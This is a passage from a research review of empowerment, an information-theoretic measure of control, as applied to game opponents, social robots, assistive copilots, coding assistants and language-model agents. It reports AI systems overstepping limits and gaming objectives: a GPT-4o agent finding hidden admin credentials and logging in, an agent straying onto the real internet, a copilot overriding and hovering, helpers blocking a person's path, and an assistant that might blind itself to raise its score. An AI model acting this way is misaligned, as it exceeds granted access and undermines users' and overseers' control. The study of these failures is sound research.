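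The study is also qualitative. The researchers argue that game scores cannot capture whether behaviour is novel or believable, so they watched and described individual scenes. They chose combinations of abilities and surroundings that produced the biggest differences in behaviour, and they did not test the weights systematically. They also controlled the player themselves, so the scenes show what behaviour the rule can produce but not how often it would do so. They planned a follow-up with software players to remove their own influence on the results.

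The later master's thesis at Aalto University ran that kind of test, and its hostile setting lowered the player's score. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game* also found that the weights affected how often the player and the opponent chose each action. These results support the claim that the rule produces effective opponents. They are weaker evidence that the measure can detect a loss of options, because a player's score can also fall simply from being attacked more often.

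There is even less evidence from human players. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the related EU project up to November 2019, mentions experiments with people on the relationship between empowerment and challenge but doesn't describe any in which they played against these opponents. No one has tested whether a person held in the lava would feel more controlled than one who was killed, as the opponent's two choices suggest.

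## Robots that take account of the control of people nearby

A robot that shares a building with people usually has its own job, but its actions can also widen or narrow their options. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed using empowerment to guide such a robot when its job doesn't determine what it should do. They offered this as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority.

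Asimov's laws are hard to program because they depend on words like "harm", whose meaning people themselves dispute in court. Salge and Polani put a computable quantity in place of each law:

| Quantity the robot raises | Whose actions, whose sensor | Meant to secure | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's actions, person's sensor | Protection from danger and obstruction | First |
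| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions, robot's sensor | Responsiveness to the person | Second |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions, robot's sensor | Self-preservation | Third |

The transfer term values the person's influence over the robot, whereas the dungeon companion valued its own influence over the player. Salge and Polani wanted to avoid giving a robot any incentive to take control away from a person. They did not claim that the three quantities are a complete account of ethical behaviour.

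### A laser, a shutdown ring and a mirror

In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way, and a robot can interrupt the beam with its body without being harmed. When the person is near the beam, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in front of the laser, because they can then walk past. Their empowerment is low if the robot stands right beside them, because it takes up space they could have used. A robot maximising human empowerment would therefore step into the beam when the person was close enough to benefit, without any rule about lasers.

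The calculation does not include the laser's purpose. If someone had installed it to keep people away from a dangerous machine, the robot would still have a reason to block it, unless the horizon were long enough to include the injury the machine could cause.

In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off when a person comes too close. The person can stop the robot by walking up to it, so human-to-robot transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the person, at the shutdown distance, and the robot's own empowerment begins to drop there. Salge and Polani conclude more generally that control over something two agents share, here the robot's position, is limited, and if one agent has all of it, the other has none.

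In a variant, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. Transfer empowerment is then highest at some distance from the person, where the robot has a clear view and isn't at risk of shutdown. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn reactions like this and use them as gestures to direct the robot. But transfer empowerment is a weak proxy for obedience, because any reliable reaction to the person raises it. A robot that always stepped into the person's path could score as well as one that always stepped out of it, and only the human empowerment term would be higher for the second.

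The paper also describes a physical robot, built by Leu and colleagues in 2013, that followed a person around a room with obstacles and avoided a narrow passage that would have restricted its own movement. Its designers programmed it to follow the person as a separate behavior and used only the robot's own empowerment, so it doesn't test whether a robot can protect anyone else's empowerment.

### What Salge and Polani concede

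Besides the choice of horizon, they acknowledge that the robot must recognise people and have a workable model of what those people can do and perceive. If the designer lets the person and the robot both sense the whole environment, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment are equal, so the distinction between protecting the person and responding to them depends on giving the person and the robot different sensors.

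Salge and Polani also have no principled way to weigh the three quantities. A strict ranking would follow Asimov, but they argue that this would mean maximising human empowerment alone, because two actions nearly always differ at least slightly in their effect on it. (Their laser simulation has a large area where the robot's position makes no difference to the person, so ties may be more common than they suggest.) They also find the ranking implausible in extreme cases, since Asimov's laws would require a robot to allow the destruction of every robot on Earth rather than scratch one person.

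Their proposed solution is a conjecture that, with a long enough horizon, a robot that maximised only human empowerment would also look after itself and respond to people, because a broken or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later. Nobody has computed such a case, and very long horizons can make empowerment similar in every situation.

The last difficulty is specific to shared environments. The standard empowerment calculation is open-loop, meaning it considers only sequences of actions fixed in advance. Suppose a robot is about to step left or right at random, and all that counts is whether a person gets past it. Someone who can watch the robot first can choose to pass or stay put, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who has to commit to a side beforehand gets past only half the time, which gives 0.32 bits. The open-loop calculation therefore understates the control of anyone who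 adapts to others, as people in a corridor constantly do. For this reason, Salge and Polani say they have not considered true multi-agent empowerment.

Later researchers have worked on parts of this problem. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* starts from the open-loop formulation, and Shah and colleagues extended empowerment to groups in 2026. The groups were a simulated flock and a pair of simulated agents joined by a tendon, and neither included people.

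### Training a robot to make way

Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the human empowerment term into the training of a robot that has to cross a crowd. The reward at each moment is:

Reward = 0.75 × pedestrians' empowerment + 0.25 × task reward

The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone. (The update rule printed later in the paper adds the two parts without these weights.)

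Three neural networks estimate empowerment one step ahead. One proposes movements for a pedestrian, another predicts the pedestrian's surroundings after each movement, and the third estimates the movement from the surroundings before and after it. If the third network's estimate is accurate, the movement must have affected the surroundings. Its accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and training adjusts the proposed movements to raise that bound, which approximates the maximum in the definition. The sensor is a grid map centred on each pedestrian, showing where the neighbours are and how fast they are moving.

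The simulated crowd had five pedestrians, all controlled by ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule under which each agent assumes that the others will do their share of the avoiding. The robot trained for 10,000 episodes, and van der Heiden and colleagues then compared it over 500 test runs with ORCA and three reinforcement learning methods: CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL. ORCA had no collisions. CADRL collided in 3.5% of runs, LSTM-RL in 2.2%, SARL in 0.2% and the empowerment-trained robot in 0.1%, so the last two differed by less than one collision over 500 runs.

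The difference from SARL was in the effect on the pedestrians. For comparison, the researchers also ran a robot that the pedestrians could not see, so it could not influence them.

| Robot | Robot's travel time | Pedestrians' travel time | Distance from pedestrians | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0.85 m | 0.73 m/s³ |
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 0.41 m | 0.77 m/s³ |
| Empowerment-trained | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0.43 m | 0.51 m/s³ |

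SARL had learned that people would get out of its way, which delayed them by an average of 1.6 seconds each. The empowerment-trained robot took 0.3 seconds longer, but the pedestrians' average time was the same as it would have been with no visible robot. In one illustrated run, it waited while three people passed, and all five pedestrians had reached their goals by the time it reached its own. SARL finished that run sooner, when only two of the five pedestrians had reached theirs.

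The travel times are good evidence that the trained robot was less disruptive in the simulator, which neither collisions nor distance would have revealed. But travel time is far easier to measure than empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues also did not compare their robot with one trained on a simpler courtesy rule, such as a penalty for delaying people, so it is unclear whether empowerment was needed or whether any incentive to wait would have been enough.

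### Scoring robots by what pedestrians can do

Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, proposed using human empowerment to evaluate robots rather than to train them. They estimate it one step ahead from the same kind of map with a similar set of networks, but they fit the first network to pedestrians' actual movements. Their definition takes the maximum over policies, but their procedure comes closer to estimating effective empowerment.

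They tested four planners in a modified version of the same simulator, with 500 runs each. The planners were ORCA without a safety margin; SARL; SAC, a general reinforcement-learning method; and Linear, which drives straight to the goal at constant speed. Everyone starts on a circle and heads for the opposite side, so they all meet in the middle. Pedestrians' readings started high, dropped as people converged and recovered afterwards, as they should.

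For each run, Baddam and colleagues averaged empowerment over time and then over all pedestrians. SAC and Linear each differed significantly from every other planner, but ORCA and SARL did not differ significantly from each other. Success rates were 99% for SAC, 45.6% for ORCA, 44% for SARL and 5% for Linear, where a run failed if there was a collision or the robot ran out of time. Empowerment therefore distinguished only the planners that success rates already distinguished. It may still be a useful measure, but the experiment gives no example of a planner that does well on the older measures and poorly on empowerment.

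A statistical difference also doesn't establish which robot is more considerate, because a collision ends the run early and can raise the average empowerment. Baddam and colleagues note that planners with low success rates can still have high empowerment. In an invented example, a pedestrian has 2 bits for six seconds, 1 bit for the next six in the crowded middle, and 2 bits for the last six, which averages 1.67 bits. If the robot hits someone after seven seconds, the average over the shortened run is 1.86 bits.

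The comparison with distance covers a single ORCA run. In it, a discomfort alarm stayed at zero until people were very close and then spiked, while empowerment changed gradually. This is an advantage over a yes-or-no alarm, but distance itself also changes gradually.

It is also not entirely clear what the numbers measure. If the map shows only neighbours, a pedestrian with nobody in range should have a reading of zero, because every step leads to the same empty map. Yet the readings were high at the start, when people were far apart. Either the map covers much of the circle or the networks' estimate departs from the definition. Baddam and colleagues also define a cell as occupied when a human is in it, which would leave out the robot, but elsewhere they describe the map as covering neighbouring agents in general.

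### A robot in a doorway

A doorway is a better test of whether empowerment adds anything, because a robot can do a lot of obstructing there without moving. Suppose a doorway one cell wide joins two large rooms, and a person stands in the cell in front of it. The robot parks in the doorway. Counting the cells the person can reach gives these readings:

| Horizon | Doorway clear | Robot parked in it | Loss |
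|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 3 steps | 4.39 bits | 4 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 5 steps | 5.73 bits | 5.17 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 10 steps | 7.67 bits | 6.92 bits | 0.75 bits |

A robot blocking the doorway reduces the person's empowerment at every horizon in the table, even though it doesn't collide with them and, if they stand back to wait, doesn't enter their personal space. A longer horizon also shows whether the robot stays or only pauses. The ten-step loss is 0.75 bits if it stays and 0.25 bits if it clears the doorway after two steps, while the one-step loss at the start is 0.32 bits in both cases.

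Neither crowd study could pass this test as designed. Both look one step ahead, and their maps show moving neighbours but no walls, so a robot in a doorway looks the same as one in the middle of an open floor. Van der Heiden and colleagues list the effect of stationary objects as future work.

A method that compares pedestrians' paths can also fail to detect that a robot is blocking the doorway, but for a different reason. *SACSoN* (2023) describes a robot trained to avoid changing the paths people would have taken if the robot had stood still. A robot already standing still in the doorway matches this reference policy exactly, so its penalty for changing people's paths is zero. The paper mentions an absent robot as another possible reference, which would reveal the obstruction.

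Designers can also write rules for specific situations. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a narrow-doorway trial in which the robot has to wait outside if the person gets there first. Following such a rule takes less computation and is more predictable than calculating anyone's empowerment, but the rule only covers situations its designers anticipated. The argument for a general measure is that it could also cover the others. In August 2026, several delivery robots leaving their station in Chicago rerouted at the same time and clogged a pavement, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A rule about how one robot should pass one pedestrian might well have permitted each robot's route.

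### When the crowd does most of the restricting

Baddam and colleagues found that empowerment fell steadily as they added pedestrians, with only minor differences between planners. A low reading in a busy station therefore mostly reflects how crowded the station is. To measure the robot's effect, an investigator has to compare readings for the same crowd with and without the robot.

On a grid, that contribution can be larger in a crowd than in the open. If other pedestrians occupy three of the four cells next to someone, a robot that takes the last one removes the person's only way out. The loss is one bit, compared with 0.32 bits on an empty floor. But removing any one of the three pedestrians would restore the same bit, so the comparison doesn't single out the robot, and dividing responsibility among the four needs further rules. The robot contributes nothing at short range if it stands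 behind a row of people who are already in the way.

Averaging control across a crowd hides losses that fall on one person. If a robot takes one bit of control from one pedestrian in twenty for the whole run, the crowd's average drops by only 0.05 bits. Someone evaluating the robot would also want to know how much control the worst-affected person lost.

The comparison also requires rerunning the whole crowd's movement without the robot, not just deleting the robot from a recording, because people who dodge a robot get in each other's way. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) did this by simulating pedestrians with and without a force that represents the robot's influence. They measured how far the robot diverted people's paths, but the same pair of simulations could be used to measure empowerment.

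The result would depend on how realistic the simulated pedestrians are. *PopNavShift* (2026) reports that changing the model of pedestrian behaviour changed the ranking of some robot controllers. Both empowerment studies simulated all their test crowds with ORCA, in which pedestrians cooperate to avoid collisions. People who were distracted, in a hurry or unable to step aside quickly could lose more control to the same robot. Predicting what real people would have done if the robot had acted differently is even harder. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), the researchers edited videos to change a robot's behaviour but left the pedestrians' movements unchanged because they couldn't predict how the pedestrians would respond.

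### Tests with people

The only test of an empowerment-trained robot with human participants in this line of work was done on a screen. Van der Heiden and colleagues had 30 people steer a simulated pedestrian across the robot's path and rate the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment-trained robot scored highest, ahead of SARL and the invisible robot, and the ratings differed significantly across the three. These ratings don't measure how much control participants had, since a robot that waits for people to pass would probably score well regardless of why it waits.

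Baddam and colleagues used no human participants and called for user studies to check whether their measurements match people's perceptions. Similar doubts apply to older measures. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) points out that navigation metrics often lack such experimental support.

Trials with physical robots have measured things other than people's control. In *AToM* (2025), ten people each negotiated a doorway with a wheeled robot twenty times, without a collision. The robot became more efficient as each person's behaviour became consistent. One participant settled into always going first, while another went first for several rounds and later began giving way. A collision count does not capture this difference. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) reports ratings of real-robot trials for qualities such as smoothness and unobtrusiveness. *How Human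 Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) covers people's productivity, the directness of their paths and their discomfort in tight spaces.

Nobody appears to have both computed the empowerment of people around a physical robot and asked those people how much control they felt they had. Researchers haven't yet agreed on how to ask. The review *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) calls for standard definitions and questionnaires, and for longer studies outside the laboratory.

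## Assistants trained to widen one person's control

Unlike a robot crossing a crowd, an assistant has no task except to help, so it needs some idea of what would help. Usually it infers the person's goal from their actions and works towards that. This goes wrong if the person acts erratically, or if their real goal isn't among the ones the assistant considers. Some researchers instead train the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, so it doesn't have to infer a goal. Like the game companion's designers, they assume that more control helps with most goals.

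*AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person whose hallway is full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through or clear a path, but only clearing a path leaves the person in charge of where they go. In another example, a robot controls four doors. Opening door B or C gives the person somewhere new to go, but door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C.

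### Empowerment as part of the reward

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever else the assistant should care about, such as avoiding collisions:

Reward = original reward + c × person's empowerment

The coefficient c sets how much the person's control counts. The assistant then learns a policy by reinforcement learning.

Du and colleagues began with a gridworld in which a simulated person heads straight for a goal that the assistant can't see. Blocks trap the person, and only the assistant can move them. The assistant estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible continuations, counting the distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and taking the logarithm of that count. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with ones that infer the goal, running 100 trials in each setting. The step counts they report cover only successful trials.

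| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from a short list that includes it | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from a short list that omits it | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

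The assistants that inferred the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and the trial ran out of time. The empowerment assistant never got stuck like this, but it was slower, and an assistant with a short, correct list of goals did better overall.

The assistant tried to increase only the person's control. But its count may have measured more than that control, because it included the positions of blocks that only the assistant could move.

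### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander for a test with people. In this game, the pilot fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. An artificial copilot shares the controls. It receives data on the lander's motion and the pilot's last 20 inputs but not the flags' location, and it overrides an input only if it rates that input sufficiently worse than the best alternative.

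Computing empowerment would have taken too long with a person at the controls, so the researchers used a faster proxy. The program simulated ten random flights from the lander's current state and measured the variance of their final positions. The researchers treated a higher variance as a sign of more control. The copilot's reward was the reward for landing between the flags plus 0.001 times this variance.

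Before recruiting anyone, they tried the copilot with simulated pilots that each had a different defect. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the variance term | Copilot with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes wrong actions 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
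| Only steers left and right | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The variance term helped three of the four pilots and made almost no difference to the other. The pilot that does nothing also landed more often, even though it exercises no control. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the copilot flying better by itself, and landing rate can't distinguish that improvement from an increase in the pilot's control.

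Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the variance term and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

When asked whether they had sufficient control over the lander, participants gave the empowerment copilot 4.7 and the other 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest the result was mixed because the copilot kept the lander steady and slow but left them with less command of the side thrusters. They lost some influence over the lander's immediate movements and gained influence over where it landed. Whether they had more control depends on which kind of influence is measured.

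### When the goal costs options

A peer reviewer of *AvE* (2020) pointed out that the variance term rewards the copilot for preventing landings, since a lander close to the ground has few places left to end up. The researchers had seen the copilot override the pilot and hover when they set the term's weight too high.

They acknowledge that empowerment misleads an assistant whenever a person has to give up options to reach a goal, such as one inside a tunnel. Suppose the tunnel is two cells deep and opens onto a wide floor. A person's one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits in front of the tunnel, 1.58 in the first cell and 1 at the end, for a total of 4.90 bits. If the assistant blocks the entrance and the person waits in front of it, their empowerment is 2 bits at each of the three steps, or 6 in total, so an assistant that maximizes the sum would block the tunnel.

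Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) observed this kind of obstruction in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. Their helper learns to maximise the "choice" of another agent, the leader, which is roughly the number of states the leader can reach. In one gridworld, the leader wants an apple at the end of a dead-end passage. With a short horizon and a high weight on future rewards, the helper blocked the entrance. With a long horizon and the same weight, it moved out of the way.

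A long horizon helps because it includes the walk back out of the passage, so going in no longer looks like much of a loss. A long horizon and a high weight on the future also worked best in another gridworld, where the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the *AvE* assistant in both gridworlds with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, and no horizon worked in both. At 3 steps, for example, it opened the door but blocked the passage. They suspect its estimate mixes the two agents' empowerment.

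A longer horizon can't help with a choice that nobody can undo. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays. An assistant that tried to keep those options open would work against the family.

### Variety without control

Unlike empowerment, the choice measures require no knowledge of which actions the leader took. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn just by watching what happens, without a simulator in which to try out the leader's possible actions. They define three versions:

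- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so a state that hardly ever occurs adds little.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, and serves as a shortcut when every action leads to a different state.

All three measures are calculated for the policy the leader actually follows. Entropic choice is the H(S) term of mutual information without subtracting H(S | A), the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that it therefore equals effective empowerment when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are partly random, omitting H(S | A) makes a large difference.

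Suppose a hotel guest uses a lift with buttons for floors 2 and 3, and presses each button half the time. Then a fault makes the lift stop at floor 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random, whichever button the guest presses.

| Measure | Working lift | Faulty lift |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 2 floors | 4 floors |
| Entropic choice | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Variance of the final floor | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Immediate choice | 1 bit | 1 bit |
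| Effective empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The guest has lost all control over where the lift goes, but discrete choice and entropic choice both double, so a helper that maximised entropic choice would break the lift. The variance that the lunar copilot used rises fivefold. Immediate choice stays the same, because the guest presses the buttons as before.

The reviewer who predicted the hovering also raised this problem for *AvE*, using the example of a motorised wheelchair. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always ends with the occupant on the other side of the road, while jaywalking can end in many ways, so a score based on variance would be higher for jaywalking. The researchers accept that their shortcut works only when noise is low and about equal everywhere.

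Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate entropic choice given the helper's own actions, so the helper can't raise the score by moving unpredictably. Random events in the environment still count as the leader's choice, and so would the unpredictable behaviour of any third agent.

The larger experiments used only immediate choice, because estimating states far ahead took too much computation. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader averaged 55.3% of its maximum immediate choice and 94.3% of its maximum reward with a cooperative partner, compared with 19.1% and 4.0% with a random one. A helper trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice was almost as useful as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers shared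 the leader's reward.

These results are strong for a score that contains no goal, with two qualifications. First, the experimenters computed the score directly from the leader's policy, which a helper that only watches would have to estimate. Second, immediate choice also measures indecision. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader favours better actions, so the score is highest when all the leader's actions look equally good or equally useless, for example when it is wandering an empty field with nothing to aim for.

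The experiments measured only the leader's choice. In tag, the helpers succeeded partly by getting in the pursuers' way, but nobody measured how this affected the pursuers' options.

### Estimating control by matching actions to futures

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues return to a measure that does subtract the randomness. They estimate the person's effective empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones.

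One network takes as input the current state, the assistant's action, the person's action and a batch of possible later states, only one of which actually followed. It is trained to score that state above the others. With enough training, its score for a later state approaches, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more likely that state is after the current state and both actions than it is in general. A second network is trained the same way, but without the person's action as input. Subtracting the second score from the first gives an estimate, on a log scale, of how much more likely the person's action made the later state.

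This can be calculated in bits for the two-button agent. Suppose one press in ten sends it the wrong way. An observer who doesn't know which button it pressed gives each direction a probability of 0.5. If it pressed the left button, the probability of moving left is 0.9, which is 1.8 times as high, so moving left scores 0.85 bits. The probability of moving right is 0.1, a fifth as high as before, so moving right scores −2.32 bits. The average of the two scores, weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information.

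The assistant's reward is this difference in scores. Training alternates between improving the networks on recorded interactions and improving the assistant's policy. The later state comes from a randomly chosen moment, so one estimate covers both near and distant effects, and the method doesn't require simulating the environment. The estimate can be off by a constant, which doesn't affect what the assistant learns but makes the raw number unreliable as a count of bits.

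Myers and colleagues tested the method on the trapped-person gridworld with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, it did as well as *AvE* but learned more slowly. In the harder versions, it did much better than *AvE*, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They then tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the person's role. The table shows average rewards.

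| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Assistant that infers the reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The contrastive method came first in all three kitchens. The random assistant did surprisingly well, beating *AvE* in every kitchen, so beating *AvE* here is weak evidence that a method is good. In one illustrated game, the trained assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, which increased the effect of the person's action. A second pot was nearly full, and a cook who only wanted to finish a dish might have gone to that one instead.

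The paper also contains a theorem connecting empowerment to what people want:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here β describes how reliably the person picks the better action, and e is the constant 2.72 (rounded). High effective empowerment therefore guarantees that the person does well on average, provided the horizon is long enough and every state is reachable. The average is taken over goals spread evenly across all states. Real people's goals are much less evenly spread, and the theorem does not guarantee that someone whose goal is in the tunnel will do well.

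Myers and colleagues tested their method without human participants. The method assumes that the assistant can observe the person's actions, which is easy in a game but often hard elsewhere. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might learn to do so to raise its score.

They measured only the single simulated person's control, and they note that designers have to consider whose empowerment to maximise. Yang and colleagues later tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant maximises the user's empowerment.

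### Reading control from text

In a gridworld, a program can detect when two situations are the same. An agent that works through text may read "you are at column 1, row 2" once and the same fact in different words later, and a program that compares the strings would treat these as different states.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, solve this by turning each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then applying Myers and colleagues' subtraction to those numbers. The agent is a language model that plays games, browses websites or uses software tools. They measure only the agent's own control, not that of a user or any other party.

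The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with exact calculations in a text gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With randomly reworded descriptions, the typical error of the exact-match calculation in the gridworld was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for the estimates.

Effective empowerment also depended on how well the agent reasoned. In the gridworld, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when the researchers removed the instruction to reason in writing before each move, even though the world and the available moves were the same. If other agents were present, an investigator might wrongly blame one of them for such a drop. In some games, Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum over all policies. Comparing effective empowerment with that maximum helps to distinguish options the agent has lost from options it fails to use.

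On WebArena, a set of realistic websites, four older models including GPT-4o and o3 attempted tasks in four areas. Estimated control rose with success in three areas, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. It did not in the shopping area, where agents could move around easily but perhaps had trouble reasoning about prices. Across all areas the correlation was a modest 0.39, but simple measures of variety, such as how evenly an agent's visits were spread over pages, reached at most 0.16. On a customer-service benchmark, one of these variety measures ranked the models almost backwards, because weaker models tried more different things.

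Even after subtracting the noise, useless influence can produce a high reading. In the retail part of that benchmark, small models invented invalid commands, and each command produced a different error message. Their readings were high because their actions determined what came next. Similarly, one model left the test websites for the real internet in 40% of its attempts at one set of tasks, which increased its reading but accomplished nothing.

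Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 that an assistant can make the same mistake on a person's behalf. Suppose one control panel has four buttons, each of which achieves one of four things its user might want, and another panel only sets a lamp to any of 256 colours. The first gives the user 2 bits of empowerment and the second gives 8, so an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment would install the second.

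In the case study most useful for safety monitoring, Song and colleagues removed an agent's automatic access to a shop's administration pages and hid the username and password elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value reflects estimation error. The measure identified the moment the agent gained access without using any prior information that passwords matter. It did not measure whether the shop's owner lost any control. Song and colleagues add that it doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

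### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to assist programmers. Many coding assistants suggest a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix where the assistant assumed something wrong. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

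The Empower method needs only examples of finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text after the cut. It multiplies these probabilities one by one and stops before the product falls below a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.5, the products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.86 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

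Entropy is linked to empowerment as an upper bound, because the information that a programmer's next piece of text carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the entropy of that text. If everyone would type the same thing, the programmer gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant type it. But text can be hard to predict without having any influence. The wording of a comment, for example, has no effect on what the program does. Empower therefore gives a reason to think that the assistant takes over little control, but it doesn't measure how much control the programmer has afterwards.

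Like effective empowerment itself, the bound doesn't count options that a person never uses, so an assistant may take over any decision that a programmer makes predictably. People probably want this for boilerplate code, but it's less clear that they want it for habits they might one day want to break.

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on 4,138 programming problems, with solutions written by another language model instead of a human. They then tested the assistants on 554 new problems. A language model again played the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add some code. The table shows the share of problems solved with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as the assistant.

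| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as the programmer | Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 28.2% |
| Trained to suggest the next 20 pieces of text | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| No extra training | 6.4% | 17.0% |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 192%, is measured against an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning. With the stronger programmer, that fine-tuning made the assistant perform worse than it did untrained, and the improvement over the untrained assistant is about 66%. The tables include no score for a programmer working alone.

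Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. Each participant first spent 25 minutes on a problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
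| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. Participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not significant. The study is good evidence that people prefer this assistant, but weaker evidence that they prefer it because it leaves them in control, since its suggestions were also less frequent and half as long. An assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions without regard to decision points would have been a more informative comparison. The training considered only the programmer's influence, not that of other people, such as a colleague who has to maintain the code.

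### Conversations with chatbots

People now ask language models for advice about most things, not just for help with code. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for the risk of "disempowerment". The paper uses the word to mean that a user is left with a distorted picture of reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values, rather than to mean a drop in measured control. The researchers found a severe risk in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships.

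Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, and does whatever it replies, still has every option they had before, so an information-theoretic measure of control could easily miss their deference to the chatbot.

The study also examined a preference model, a program that scores responses during an assistant's training by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers tested it with 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, such as a verdict on a question of values that the user should decide. It sometimes favoured such an answer even when a better one was available, possibly because people tend to like these answers in the short term. *Who's in Charge?* therefore suggests building preference models that include the user's empowerment as a training signal. Ellis and colleagues' threshold wouldn't supply that signal in its current form, because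 it measures how predictable a person's text is, and a user who is used to deferring may be very predictable.

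## Assistants that take control from a bystander: the Disempower-Grid experiments

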